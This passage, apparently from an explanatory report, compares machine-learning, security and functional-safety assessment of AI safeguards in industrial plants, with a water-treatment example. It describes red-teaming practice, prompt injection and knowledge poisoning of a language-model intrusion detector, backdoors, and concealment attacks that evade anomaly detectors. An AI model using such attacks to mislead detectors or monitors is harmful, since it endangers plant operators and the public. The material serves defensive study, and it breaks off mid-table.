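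Engineers estimate the 0.005 from the failure records of the parts. A valve that has seized open may show no sign of it until the day somebody needs it closed, so staff carry out proof tests, which exercise the safeguard in order to reveal hidden faults. If dangerous hidden faults arise at a constant rate $\lambda$ and staff test at intervals of $\tau$, a fault lies undiscovered for half an interval on average, which gives

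$$\text{average probability of failure on demand}\approx\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

With one such fault per 100 years and a test every year, the answer is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.005. Testing every two years doubles it to 0.01, which drops the shutdown to level 1. The formula assumes every test finds every fault and the repair is perfect.

It also covers only random hardware failures, such as those from ageing and stress. Rausand contrasts these with systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a programming error or a mistake in the specification. Only a change to the design or the procedures can remove them. Engineers cannot predict these failures from repair records, so IEC 61508 also has rules for how they specify, review and test the design, and these rules become stricter at higher levels.

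### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a vendor offers a learned shutdown function and says that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the true probability of failure is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent demands is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that $p$ is below 0.001, the vendor needs a run of successes so long that a function with $p=0.001$ would manage it less than 5 percent of the time:

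$$(1-0.001)^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

About 3,000 successes are enough. In general, the number needed is roughly three divided by the claimed probability of failure. With one failure, the vendor would need about 4,700 demands in total to make the same claim.

A real plant can't supply this evidence, because at one demand a year, 3,000 demands take 3,000 years. Functions in constant use have much the same problem. Showing that their dangerous failure rate is below $10^{-7}$ per hour takes about 30 million hours without such a failure, or roughly 3,400 years of operation. Using a fleet of identical machines or a simulation can produce the evidence faster, though simulated results are only as good as the simulation.

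The requirement that demands be independent rules out much apparent evidence. Three thousand readings taken one second apart on a quiet afternoon are closer to one demand than to 3,000. The tests must also resemble the demands the function will meet in service, so even a perfect run of ordinary demands is poor evidence of how it will perform under attack. If the vendor retrains the model, the count arguably starts again, because the old successes belong to a different function.

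Safety engineers therefore rarely rely on a count of successes to show that a system meets a high integrity level. They combine hardware failure records with evidence about the design process, and they keep the safety function simple enough for someone to check its logic.

### Protecting the service around the part

Both professions assume that parts fail. Safety engineers expect wear and human error, and security engineers expect that somebody will eventually get in. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. Components that are safe on their own can also be vulnerable in combination. For example, one model at the waterworks might correctly reduce the flow after a leak while another keeps dosing chemicals for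 the old flow.

With a dosing model, engineers might protect the service by setting a fixed upper limit in the controller and adding a separate chlorine analyser that can close the valve. Neither safeguard depends on how the model works. The model could be wrong on one reading in fifty, because of an old sensor or an intruder, and the water would still stay within the limit as long as the safeguards worked. An engineer may therefore be less interested than a researcher in raising a model's robust accuracy from 76 to 80 percent.

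The approach needs a safe state to fall back on. Closing the dosing valve prevents an overdose, but after some hours the town is drinking water without enough disinfectant. Rausand notes that some equipment is safe only while something keeps controlling it. Aircraft in flight and hospital ventilators are examples. He also lists not acting when there is no hazard as one of the two main functions of a safety system. A security engineer would add that an attacker may trigger a shutdown on purpose, so that the town loses its supply even though the safety system works as designed.

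### Where these methods are weak

Many of the likelihoods are guesses. NIST acknowledges that organisations may find cyber threats harder to understand and predict than a plant's physical hazards. It advises those with little history to use data on similar organisations, but many industries have few published attacks. The five-step scales can also magnify a small disagreement. Suppose one assessor rates an attempted attack as moderately likely and resulting harm as highly likely, while a colleague rates each one step higher. In NIST's sample table, the first assessor's overall likelihood is moderate and the colleague's is very high, two steps apart. Both assessors can defend their ratings, but the waterworks could set quite different budgets depending on whose it uses.

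Checklists cause a different problem, because an auditor can tick off a firewall without finding out whether its rules let everything through, and ticking a box takes much less work than testing. A test can also mislead if it covers the wrong things. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a red team testing a bank. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors, but they may get in the way of someone trying to talk their way past the staff. If the team's tools don't match what the bank needs to protect, a clean report gives the bank false confidence.

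Learned models create a deeper problem for both disciplines, because their methods depend on each part having a specified behaviour. A valve can fail in only a few ways, such as sticking open, sticking closed or leaking, but a dosing model can return any number in its range, including a plausible wrong one. There is no specification of the right dose for every combination of readings, because engineers usually train a model when they can't write one.

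Some established software tests lose their value when applied to neural networks. At high integrity levels, engineers have to show that their tests exercised every branch of the program. But a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers rather than on branches in its code, so one input may run nearly every line. Full coverage would therefore provide almost no evidence that the network behaves correctly.

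Shukla, Parada and Pearlson heard similar worries in 20 interviews at 15 organisations for *Trusting the Needle in the Haystack*. Engineers usually look for faults in software by feeding it test data and checking that the output is predictable, expected and explainable. This works badly for a system meant to find patterns that people didn't expect. One interviewee wondered how an operator could tell a system that is "just acting up" from one under attack. Others wanted an accepted measure of how secure an AI system is, so that they could tell whether it was improving. The organisations were mostly in finance, retail, consulting and technology, and none was identified as a utility. Operators of physical plant have one advantage over them because they can often check a result with an independent instrument. A water plant can measure chlorine with a second analyser, for example, while a retailer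 has no equivalent way to check whether a recommendation is good.

### Extending safety standards to AI

Standards bodies have begun to address this. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization and the IEC, covers three ways of combining AI with a safety function. A learned model may form part of the safety function, for instance by deciding when to close the dosing valve. A conventional safety function may guard equipment that AI controls, as when a fixed chlorine limit overrides the dosing model. Or engineers may use AI to design or develop the safety function.

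Guarding AI with a conventional function is the easiest of these to justify with existing methods, because the safety claim depends on a fixed limit and not on the model. The limit must separate safe conditions from unsafe ones, as a limit on chlorine concentration does. A grid assistant's advice is harder to guard this way, because the same switching action may be harmless one day and dangerous the next, when another line is out of service. Putting a model inside the safety function brings back every difficulty with specification and counting.

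Nemko, a certification company, describes TR 5469 as guidance with no mandatory requirements and as a foundation for a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. The successor has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a new project in May 2024. The series was still unfinished on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on a committee draft of the examples part.

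The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, Britain's national standards body, gives the guidance part the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. The published scope also includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". This addition is welcome because a safety case that ignores attackers can go wrong in the way the shared chlorine sensor did. But general considerations do not provide a method for calculating an integrity level when someone is trying to cause the failure.

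### What AI red teams can learn from cyber red teams

Red teaming began in military war games, and security engineers have practised it for decades. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes the cybersecurity version as relatively mature and well understood, and the AI version as "fuzzier". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) had already found that AI red teaming featured prominently in policy and corporate statements, but that significant questions remained about what it meant and how it related to the older practice. A vendor's claim to have "red-teamed" a grid assistant might mean that a team spent a month trying to reach the control network, or that some staff spent an afternoon typing offensive questions.

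Sinha and colleagues compare the published work of the two communities, using an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers reported a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the surrounding network, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. Practitioners may do more than they publish, so the two groups' work may overlap more than these papers show.

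The paper recommends that AI teams adopt several habits from cybersecurity. One is to model attackers on evidence about real ones, including their goals, resources and usual methods. This would discourage the common mistake in AI research of working hard to make a model reveal something that a web search would also find. Another is to agree rules of engagement with the system's owner before testing starts. These set the scope, the testers' legal protection and the limits on what they may do, which matters a great deal when the system controls the chemicals added to drinking water. The paper also calls for better tools, because much AI attack software is research code that nobody maintains, while cybersecurity teams share well-maintained collections such as Metasploit.

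Cyber teams also need to learn new methods. Unlike a password, which either works or doesn't, a prompt injection may fail six times and succeed on the seventh identical attempt, so testers need to run repeated, randomised trials. They also need to search for rare failures that no single programming mistake explains. Many weaknesses in models have no known fix, so a report that only recommends installing an update is of little use. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to recommend designs that keep the system secure even if the model is compromised.

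Some researchers object that AI differs in kind from other software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on it while the technology is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether through a model or a misconfigured server. That is a good reason to test the whole system together, but a weaker reason for one profession to absorb the other, since a joint team still needs somebody who knows how to build an adaptive attack. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recommend one exercise for the entire system over its life and another for the model, and teams with several kinds of expertise.

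Neither paper reports a trial comparing a mixed team with two separate teams on the same system, so the case for merging the teams rests on argument and on the gap in the literature. The argument is fairly strong for the grid assistant, because its owner needs to know both how easily a doctored manual changes the assistant's advice and who can edit the manuals.

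## Why can the same system pass one assessment and fail another?

Security engineers and machine learning researchers test systems under different conditions, and a test result holds only under the conditions of the test. One can therefore pass a system that the other fails without either making a mistake.

Suppose the waterworks buys an anomaly detector to warn of attacks on its sensors and pumps. Once a minute, the detector checks the latest stretch of readings, called a window, for signs of an attack. In this invented example, it raises an alarm in 95 percent of windows during an attack and a false alarm in 1 percent of normal windows.

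### How 99 percent accuracy can mean 5,000 false alarms

A machine learning researcher would probably test the detector on a public dataset. In a widely used water treatment dataset, about 12 percent of the test readings come from attacks. On data with that mix, the detector would label 98.5 percent of windows correctly. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be 93 percent, and most reviewers would be satisfied with these results.

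Attacks on a real plant are much rarer. A year has 525,600 minutes, and if a single attack lasts ten of them, the year's alarms are

$$\text{false: } 0.01\times 525{,}590\approx 5{,}256\qquad \text{true: } 0.95\times 10=9.5$$

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{9.5}{9.5+5{,}256}\approx 0.18\%$$

Staff would see about 14 false alarms a day and, on one day of the year, nine or ten true ones. The detector works as well as it did on the test data, but attacks are now so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

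In general, if $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false alarm rate and $p$ the share of windows that contain an attack (the base rate), then

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on $f$. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent would add half a true alarm a year. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 55,000.

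Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000 and called the mistake the base-rate fallacy. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the data-mining methods of his time produced at least one false alarm per 1,000 normal events, and most newer machine learning detectors produced about one per 100. Even at one per 1,000, the waterworks would have 526 false alarms a year, and fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

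Accuracy does not reveal any of this. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998 percent of the year's windows correctly, compared with 99 percent for the working one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall (the share of attacks detected) for rare events, but warns that precision is also misleading if the test data contain too many attacks. It advises researchers to discuss false alarms in relation to how common normal events are, so that readers can work out how much checking the detector's alarms would require.

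The detector's designer could reasonably reply that staff respond to incidents, not individual windows, so the software could wait for three alarms in a row before telling anyone. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once every two years. The rule would almost never miss a ten-minute attack, and would usually delay the warning by only two minutes. But false alarms tend to share causes. If the detector misjudges a pump that is out for maintenance at 9:00, it will probably misjudge it again at 9:01 and 9:02. A buyer would need to know how the false alarms cluster, which the 1 percent figure doesn't show.

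### An intruder who ignores epsilon

The researcher might then measure robust accuracy by letting an attacker alter each reading by up to a set limit, epsilon. Even if the detector does well, the security engineer would ask how the readings reach it. If they all pass through one gateway computer, an intruder who takes it over can send the detector any numbers, including ones that differ from the true readings by more than epsilon.

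Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after examining deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. They write that most relevant attackers cannot make small, precise changes to a model's input, and that nothing would restrict attackers to such changes. They also object that robust accuracy assumes that an attacker's abilities never change. The weaknesses they found were often in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so better models alone would not have fixed them.

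Part of this argument is weaker in a water plant. An intruder on the control network may well be able to change a reading by a small, exact amount, and one who wants to go unnoticed has a reason to keep changes small. The researcher's test is therefore useful here, as long as nobody assumes the intruder must also stay within epsilon.

The 95 percent detection rate also applies only to the attacks in the test data, and whoever staged them was probably not trying to evade this detector. Adaptive attacks broke most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, and there is no reason to expect a plant's detector to be immune.

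Security engineers can accept an imperfect detector. Evtimov and colleagues recommend judging defences by work factor, the effort that an attack requires. They found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model, so a flawed model can still help protect a system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs. By this standard, the waterworks' detector could be useful, because an intruder who has to experiment on the live plant will probably set it off. The 14 false alarms a day remove much of this advantage, since the alarms caused by the intruder's failed experiments would look like more false ones.

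### Does a 5 percent miss rate reach integrity level 1?

A function that fails on 5 percent of demands has a failure probability of 0.05, which is within the band for integrity level 1, the lowest of the four grades in functional safety. A safety engineer should still reject any vendor's claim to level 1 on this basis, first because of the arithmetic.

The same 5 percent test result is compatible with very different chances of missing an attack, because it describes single windows, while a demand on the detector is a whole attack. If misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten windows would be $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion, which is far better than level 4 requires. If the detector instead misses some attacks completely and catches every window of the rest, the chance of missing an attack is 5 percent. If an attacker knows a manipulation that the detector cannot recognise,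 the chance is 100 percent whenever they use it.

Also, the numerical bands suit random failures, not ones that an attacker causes deliberately. An attacker can look for cases in which the detector fails, which makes these failures closer to systematic ones. The detector can therefore fail more often under attack than the rate measured in ordinary operation.

The benchmark is also too small. The water treatment dataset contains about 36 attacks that affected the physical process. If a detector caught all of them, we could say with 95 percent confidence that its failure probability is below 0.08, which would only just support level 1. Even that assumes the 36 attacks are a random sample of future attacks, which nobody can show.

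Finally, the detector only raises an alarm, and staff have to close the valve. If they have learned to investigate only one burst of alarms in ten, the chance that they respond to the attack in time is at most 10 percent, however good the detector is. Connecting the detector directly to the dosing valve would avoid relying on staff, but false alarms would then shut off the plant's disinfectant 14 times a day. The probability of failure on demand doesn't include the false alarm rate, even though that rate largely determines whether the safeguard works.

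The researcher, the security engineer and the safety engineer thus disagree about much more than a pass mark:

| | Machine learning research | Security engineering | Functional safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | The model | The whole system and everyone who can reach it | The safeguard, from sensor to valve |
| Adversary | Alters inputs within a stated limit | Uses any route that their means allow | Usually none, only faults and mistakes |
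| Measure | Accuracy, robust accuracy, attack success rate | Likelihood and impact of each attack | Probability of dangerous failure |
| Evidence | Repeatable tests on shared data | Threat models, penetration tests, red teams | Failure records, proof tests, design reviews |
| Meaning of success | A better score under the same rules | Remaining risk is acceptable to the owner | Risk of harm is below a set level |
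| Usual remedy | Retrain or redesign the model | Restrict access and add layers | Add an independent safeguard |

### What tests on industrial detectors have found

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is one of the most widely used sources of test data. It produces about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing and filtration. Its operators recorded 51 sensors and actuators during seven days of normal running and then four days of staged attacks. *SRLR* (2025) reports 449,919 readings in the test set, 12.14 percent of them from attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41 attacks and *PhaseNet++* (2026) counts 36. The difference is probably the five attacks that had no physical impact, according to *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control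 Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019).

The attacks in this dataset lasted from two minutes to 9.5 hours. With one reading a second, the longest attack supplies roughly 60 percent of all the attack readings, so a detector that catches only that attack has a recall of about 60 percent. PhaseNet++ avoids the unevenness of raw readings by using windows, but its test set has 546 attack windows and 2,080 normal ones, so about one window in five contains an attack. That test set is adequate for comparing detectors, but it gives little indication of how often an alarm would be real in a working plant like the invented example, where one window in 52,560 contains an attack.

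Scoring rules can raise the numbers further. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that raises an alarm at any point during an attack gets credit for detecting the whole attack. A device that flagged 1 percent of minutes at random would have a 99.7 percent chance of flagging at least one minute of a 9.5-hour attack, and would then get credit for all 570. The sequence-to-sequence study counts an alert as a detection if it arrives up to 15 minutes after the attack has ended, on the grounds that physical effects linger. That is reasonable for investigating an attack afterwards, but most such alerts would come too late for an operator trying to stop a two-minute attack.

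Point adjustment doesn't always change scores much. On a simulated power-grid control task in SRLR, it raised one weak detector's combined score (F1) only from 0.34 to 0.35. PhaseNet++ and *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) both omit it on principle, so recent papers are becoming easier to interpret.

Shi and colleagues tested whether a false alarm rate measured on old data holds on later data. They took five existing detectors, each of which predicts or reconstructs the plant's readings or checks them against learned rules, and measured how unusual each detector's errors were compared with its errors in normal operation. They set a threshold that 1 percent of the normal training data would exceed. On SWaT's later normal data, four of the five detectors exceeded it about 80 percent of the time. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a process model automatically from normal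 operation, exceeded it 1.3 percent of the time. In the invented waterworks, an 80 percent rate would mean around 420,000 false alarms a year. These would come one after another, so the rule of waiting for three in a row would not filter them out.

One remedy is to keep updating the detector's baseline for normal behavior, which Shi and colleagues did using a 12-hour window of recent data. During SWaT's longest attack, the window filled up with attack data, and the detector began to classify the attack as normal. Pausing the updates when alarms were frequent helped only in some cases. They got the best average results by updating only the detectors whose errors had drifted far from the training data, but they made that choice after seeing each whole recording, which is impossible in a live plant.

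Shi and colleagues' tests on HAI, another industrial testbed, show how a research measure and an operating measure can favour different designs. They compared two ways of turning the same model's errors into a score. With the first, a random attack reading had a 0.89 chance of scoring higher than a random normal one (a measure called AUC), against 0.84 with the second. They then set a threshold for each score that should have given false alarms on 0.5 percent of normal readings. The first gave false alarms on 2.19 percent and caught 72 percent of attack readings, while the second gave false alarms on 0.51 percent and caught 38 percent. A researcher would publish the first, but a plant that had planned its staffing around 0.5 percent might prefer the second, or would at least need to know that the first brings more than four times as many false alarms as expected.

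*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) begins with the number of alarms a control room could handle. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a 0.1 percent false alarm rate produces about three false alarms a day and a 1 percent rate about 29. Blakely fixed the rate at 0.1 percent and tested 11 detectors on a widely used simulation of a chemical plant and on recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely used the same method to generate the disturbances for both, scaling them to each instrument's normal readings. The table shows the highest percentage of disturbed readings that any detector flagged in each of two families. The classical family consists of older statistical methods, such as summarising how readings usually vary together.

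| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100 | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100 | 6 | 34 | 1 |
| Old readings replayed as live | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neural detectors that did well in the simulator did far worse at the sodium facility. The classical methods lost much less, but on the flow oscillation they also went from perfect in the simulator to nearly useless at the facility. None of the detector families in Blakely's main comparison flagged replayed readings in either place. The detectors' ranking partly carried over, with about 22 percent of pairs swapping places, so a simulator may help to draw up a shortlist.

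Older methods may not be better everywhere. Both processes ran almost entirely at a steady state, and Blakely expects neural methods to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change what they make. Only one of the processes was simulated, but they differ in other ways too, so the cause of the drop is unclear. An earlier comparison of thirty methods, which Blakely cites, found a similar drop from simulated to real data for ordinary process faults.

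Blakely's disturbances were all fixed in advance and not tailored to the detector. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested deliberate concealment. On data from WADI, a water distribution testbed, concealment reduced a detector's recall from 68 to 12 percent. An operator who knew only the 68 percent figure would have greatly overestimated the detector's protection against an informed attacker.

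### Why learned intrusion detectors were seldom deployed

Researchers had noticed the gap between published scores and practical use long before these tests. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators so rarely used machine learning to find intrusions, even though it worked well for spam filtering and product recommendations. They argued that intrusion detection is a harder kind of task. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail and looks for more of the same. An anomaly detector learns only what is normal and has to treat everything else as suspect, which assumes that the training data cover all normal activity. Sommer and Paxson called this the closed-world assumption.

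They gave five reasons why the task is difficult. Errors are expensive because an analyst has to investigate every false alarm, whereas a poor book recommendation costs a shop almost nothing. Good training data are scarce. Normal network traffic varies enormously, even within one organisation. Researchers find it hard to evaluate a detector properly, partly because they lack realistic public data. Finally, a detector flags something as unusual, but the operator needs to know what it means and what to do about it, a problem they called the semantic gap.

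Some of these reasons apply less strongly to a water plant than to an office network. Tanks fill and pumps switch on in regular patterns, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites this regularity as one reason anomaly detection became a major line of research for these systems. Testbeds such as SWaT have also provided public data that did not exist in 2010. But researchers staged the attacks in this data, and Shi and colleagues found false alarms on later normal data, as the closed-world argument would lead us to expect.

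Errors are still a serious problem. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, and they confirmed that their tools produced many false alarms. The sample is small, and the survey covered security tools in general, not only those that use machine learning.

The semantic gap has narrowed a little at most. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, note that learned detectors for industrial plants do not identify which sensor or actuator an attacker has manipulated, so operators struggle to find the cause. Researchers have proposed methods that trace an alarm to the readings that contributed most to it, but these would still not show whether an unusual event is permissible. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Reliable AI for security in a shifting world* describes research on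 security tools whose correct answers depend on local policy, because the same behaviour can be harmless in one organisation and suspicious in another. For example, a remote login at 2 a.m. might be the vendor's usual maintenance at one waterworks but a break-in at another.

Newer systems try to close the gap by giving a language model a store of security knowledge to consult and asking it to reason about an alarm. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) presents this trend as a response to the weaknesses that Sommer, Paxson and Axelsson described. The two attacks in its title are new risks of this design. An attacker who can write to the knowledge store, or to a log that the model reads, may be able to influence the verdict. The base-rate arithmetic applies to a language model as to any other detector, and attaching a fluent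 explanation to each of 5,256 false alarms could make them slower to dismiss.

Adoption of AI for security has stayed low in critical infrastructure. When Fung, Zeng and Bauer interviewed 18 practitioners for *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, plants did not commonly use AI to detect attacks, and the reasons were unclear.

### What each assessment catches

The three professions agree on some matters. None of them would accept "99 percent accurate" without knowing what the tester did. All would want new evidence after retraining, although researchers would call the result a new model, security engineers a change to the system, and safety engineers a modification. Security engineers and researchers who use adaptive attacks both assume that the attacker will learn how the defence works. Safety engineers have traditionally had less need for that assumption, and the brochure's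 level 1 claim shows what can happen without it.

Machine learning tests are the best way to find manipulations that stay within a plant's normal range. Blakely compared the detectors with a simple alarm that goes off when a sensor passes a fixed limit, the kind of safeguard a safety engineer would trust. The alarm never went off falsely, but it caught nothing in the main tests, where the disturbances were designed to stay within the limits. Even against the most severe disturbances, it typically flagged only 11 percent of the affected readings. A penetration tester might show that an intruder can reach the sensor feed, but would not normally measure how far the readings could move before the detector flagged them.

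A security assessment covers attack routes that don't appear in a dataset. The SWaT recordings, for example, would not reveal that the detector and the control-room displays share a gateway, or that the vendor uses the same password at every site. If an intruder can use one of these routes to switch the detector off, its recall no longer matters.

Safety engineers understand physical faults and what happens after the alarm. They consider a sensor stuck at one value an ordinary fault and would test for it early. In Blakely's tests, a detector that looks for sudden changes rated stuck sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones, because a frozen reading never fluctuates. Another detector, which compares the readings' levels, distinguished stuck sensors from healthy ones almost perfectly. An average score across all disturbances could easily have hidden this difference, and a buyer might have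 chosen the wrong detector for a plant with ageing instruments.

Plant knowledge can also reduce false alarms. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes detectors on SWaT that check invariants, relationships that must always hold under the plant's design. For example, a tank's level must rise when water is flowing in and none is flowing out. The researchers saw no false alarms during normal operation, although they caution that incomplete invariants could cause some. When a motorised valve failed by itself, the detectors could not tell the failure from an attack, and the researchers did not count this as a false alarm. A safety engineer would agree, since the valve needs attention either way, but a security engineer would have to find out the cause, because an intruder who moved the valve may still be inside the network after the repair.

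Blakely's study combines some of these strengths. It drew its disturbances from a hazard analysis of the sodium facility, using a safety method extended to include compromised sensors and controllers as causes of unsafe control. It based the alarm budget on how often the detectors make decisions, and it followed machine learning practice in comparing them. The study did not include an attacker who had studied the detectors and adjusted the disturbances to evade them, so its detection rates describe an intruder who knows the plant, possibly well, but doesn't know how the detector works.

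## Do real attackers use the attacks that researchers study?

Many of the attacks that researchers study begin with a gradient, a calculation of how to change an input so that the model's error grows fastest. To defeat the waterworks' detector this way, an attacker would need a copy of it or a close imitation, the skill to attack that copy, and access to the sensor feed. An intruder who can already alter the sensor feed may have easier ways to cause trouble. If real attackers don't use gradients, a utility that pays for a robust model may be defending itself mainly against attacks that only researchers use.

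Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group of academics and staff from companies such as Meta and Norton, made an influential case for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). The idea came out of a research seminar in July 2022, where a speaker presented a survey of practitioners about the security of machine learning. When asked whether they secured their systems, one practitioner replied, "Why do so?" Some of the people from industry added that real attackers guess.

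### Old tricks against a working detector

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which trick people into entering their passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand.

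The detector had trouble with the vast majority of these pages because the web had changed and they were unlike anything in the training data. This is distribution shift rather than a clever attack. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the remaining pages and found decades-old evasion techniques, but no sign that attackers had used gradients.

This is useful evidence about ordinary phishing, but the pages came from the pile that the detector could not classify with confidence. A good adversarial example would make the detector classify a fake page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never reach that pile. The subset is also small, since Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if a random sample of 100 such pages contained no gradient attacks, up to 3 percent of all such pages could still be gradient attacks, by the same arithmetic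 that safety engineers apply to a run of successful demands.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector whose workings they couldn't see. Teams tried to use as few queries as possible, where a query is one page sent to the detector for a verdict. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solutions, and the winners were the last. A researcher who counts only queries would rate the winners' attack as more efficient, but it might cost more for a criminal who pays people by the hour.

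The following year's contest had a similar result. Gao, Ampel and Samtani took third place, with 46 of 80 possible points, by obfuscating the source code of ten phishing pages.

Facebook's spam detector, the third case, shows why an attack on a model may not succeed. Each of its four layers combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict depends on several layers and doesn't arrive immediately, so a spammer may never find out which layer caught the message.

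### What researchers had been studying

The same authors reviewed 1,549 papers accepted by four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 of which considered only deep learning. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and those figures covered only expenses. None measured the human effort.

From this, Apruzzese and colleagues argued for four positions. The first is that a threat model should describe the whole machine learning system, because attackers want to steal money or send spam and don't particularly care about fooling a model. It should also precisely define the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Researchers often use "white-box" for an attacker who can see inside the model and "black-box" for one who can't, but they don't agree on the details. One paper uses "white-box" for an attacker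 who knows the model's parameters but not its training data, while another calls much the same attacker "gray-box".

The second position is that threat models should include the resources that attackers and defenders need, counting people's time as well as queries and computing. A defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge therefore still has value, because such attackers are more common. This position is compatible with the demand for adaptive attacks, even though those assume that the attacker knows the defence. A utility can use adaptive attacks to learn whether a defence can fail, and resource estimates to help judge who would attempt an attack.

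The third position is that companies should work more closely with researchers, for example by paying for reports of flaws, simplifying the process of joint research and publishing outlines of how their systems fit together. The fourth is that researchers should release their code, which they had done for only half of the papers. Mistakes in experiments are easier to find when others can run them. Apruzzese and colleagues want this to happen in a "just culture", where people accept that mistakes are inevitable and try to learn from them instead of punishing whoever made them.

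### Network intrusion detectors

Phishing and spam are high-volume businesses, so they may be a poor guide to attacks on a plant. Network intrusion detectors are a closer comparison. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that outsiders usually can't see such a detector's alarms, so they get no feedback to help them find changes that evade it. Attackers also have to change real network traffic, not just the numbers the model reads. For instance, an attacker might lengthen one packet to alter the "maximum packet length", but the traffic must still do its harm, and the change must survive all the processing before the model.

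*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes simple, blind changes as the most practical attack because they require no knowledge of the model and no queries, although elShehaby and Matrawy say the results are inconsistent.

Some of these obstacles are smaller in a plant. An intruder who controls the gateway computer at the waterworks can rewrite sensor readings directly, without having to send convincing network traffic. If the control-room screens pass through the same gateway, the intruder may also see which changes set off an alarm.

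elShehaby and Matrawy found in their experiments that regular retraining can weaken gradient attacks, even when the new training data contain no adversarial examples. An attack built for last month's model may not work on this month's. But retraining can also help a patient attacker. When Shi and colleagues kept updating a detector's idea of normal behaviour, it began to accept the longest attack in the SWaT data as normal. A plant that retrains its detector therefore needs to check what it is learning from.

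### How much access do outsiders have?

Attackers can only use an attack if they have the access it requires. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what a third party could see or change in their systems, and compared the answers with the research literature's assumptions about six attacks.

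Three of the six are poisoning, evasion (the use of adversarial examples) and backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that a chosen pattern later triggers a chosen wrong answer. The other three threaten confidentiality. Model stealing means copying a model by studying its answers. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, and attribute inference means deducing other properties of that data from the model's parameters.

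All six attacks were possible against at least some participants' systems. Outsiders had the access needed for black-box evasion in about 35 percent of the systems, for model stealing in about 35 percent, and for membership inference in 37 percent. White-box evasion was possible in only 4.1 percent, and backdoors that require access to both the training data and the live inputs were possible in 4.7 percent. A quarter of participants gave outsiders no access to anything.

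Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they really can. The next table compares the number of queries that published black-box evasion attacks needed with the number that participants allowed.

| Queries available to an outsider | Evasion attacks needing this many | Participants allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
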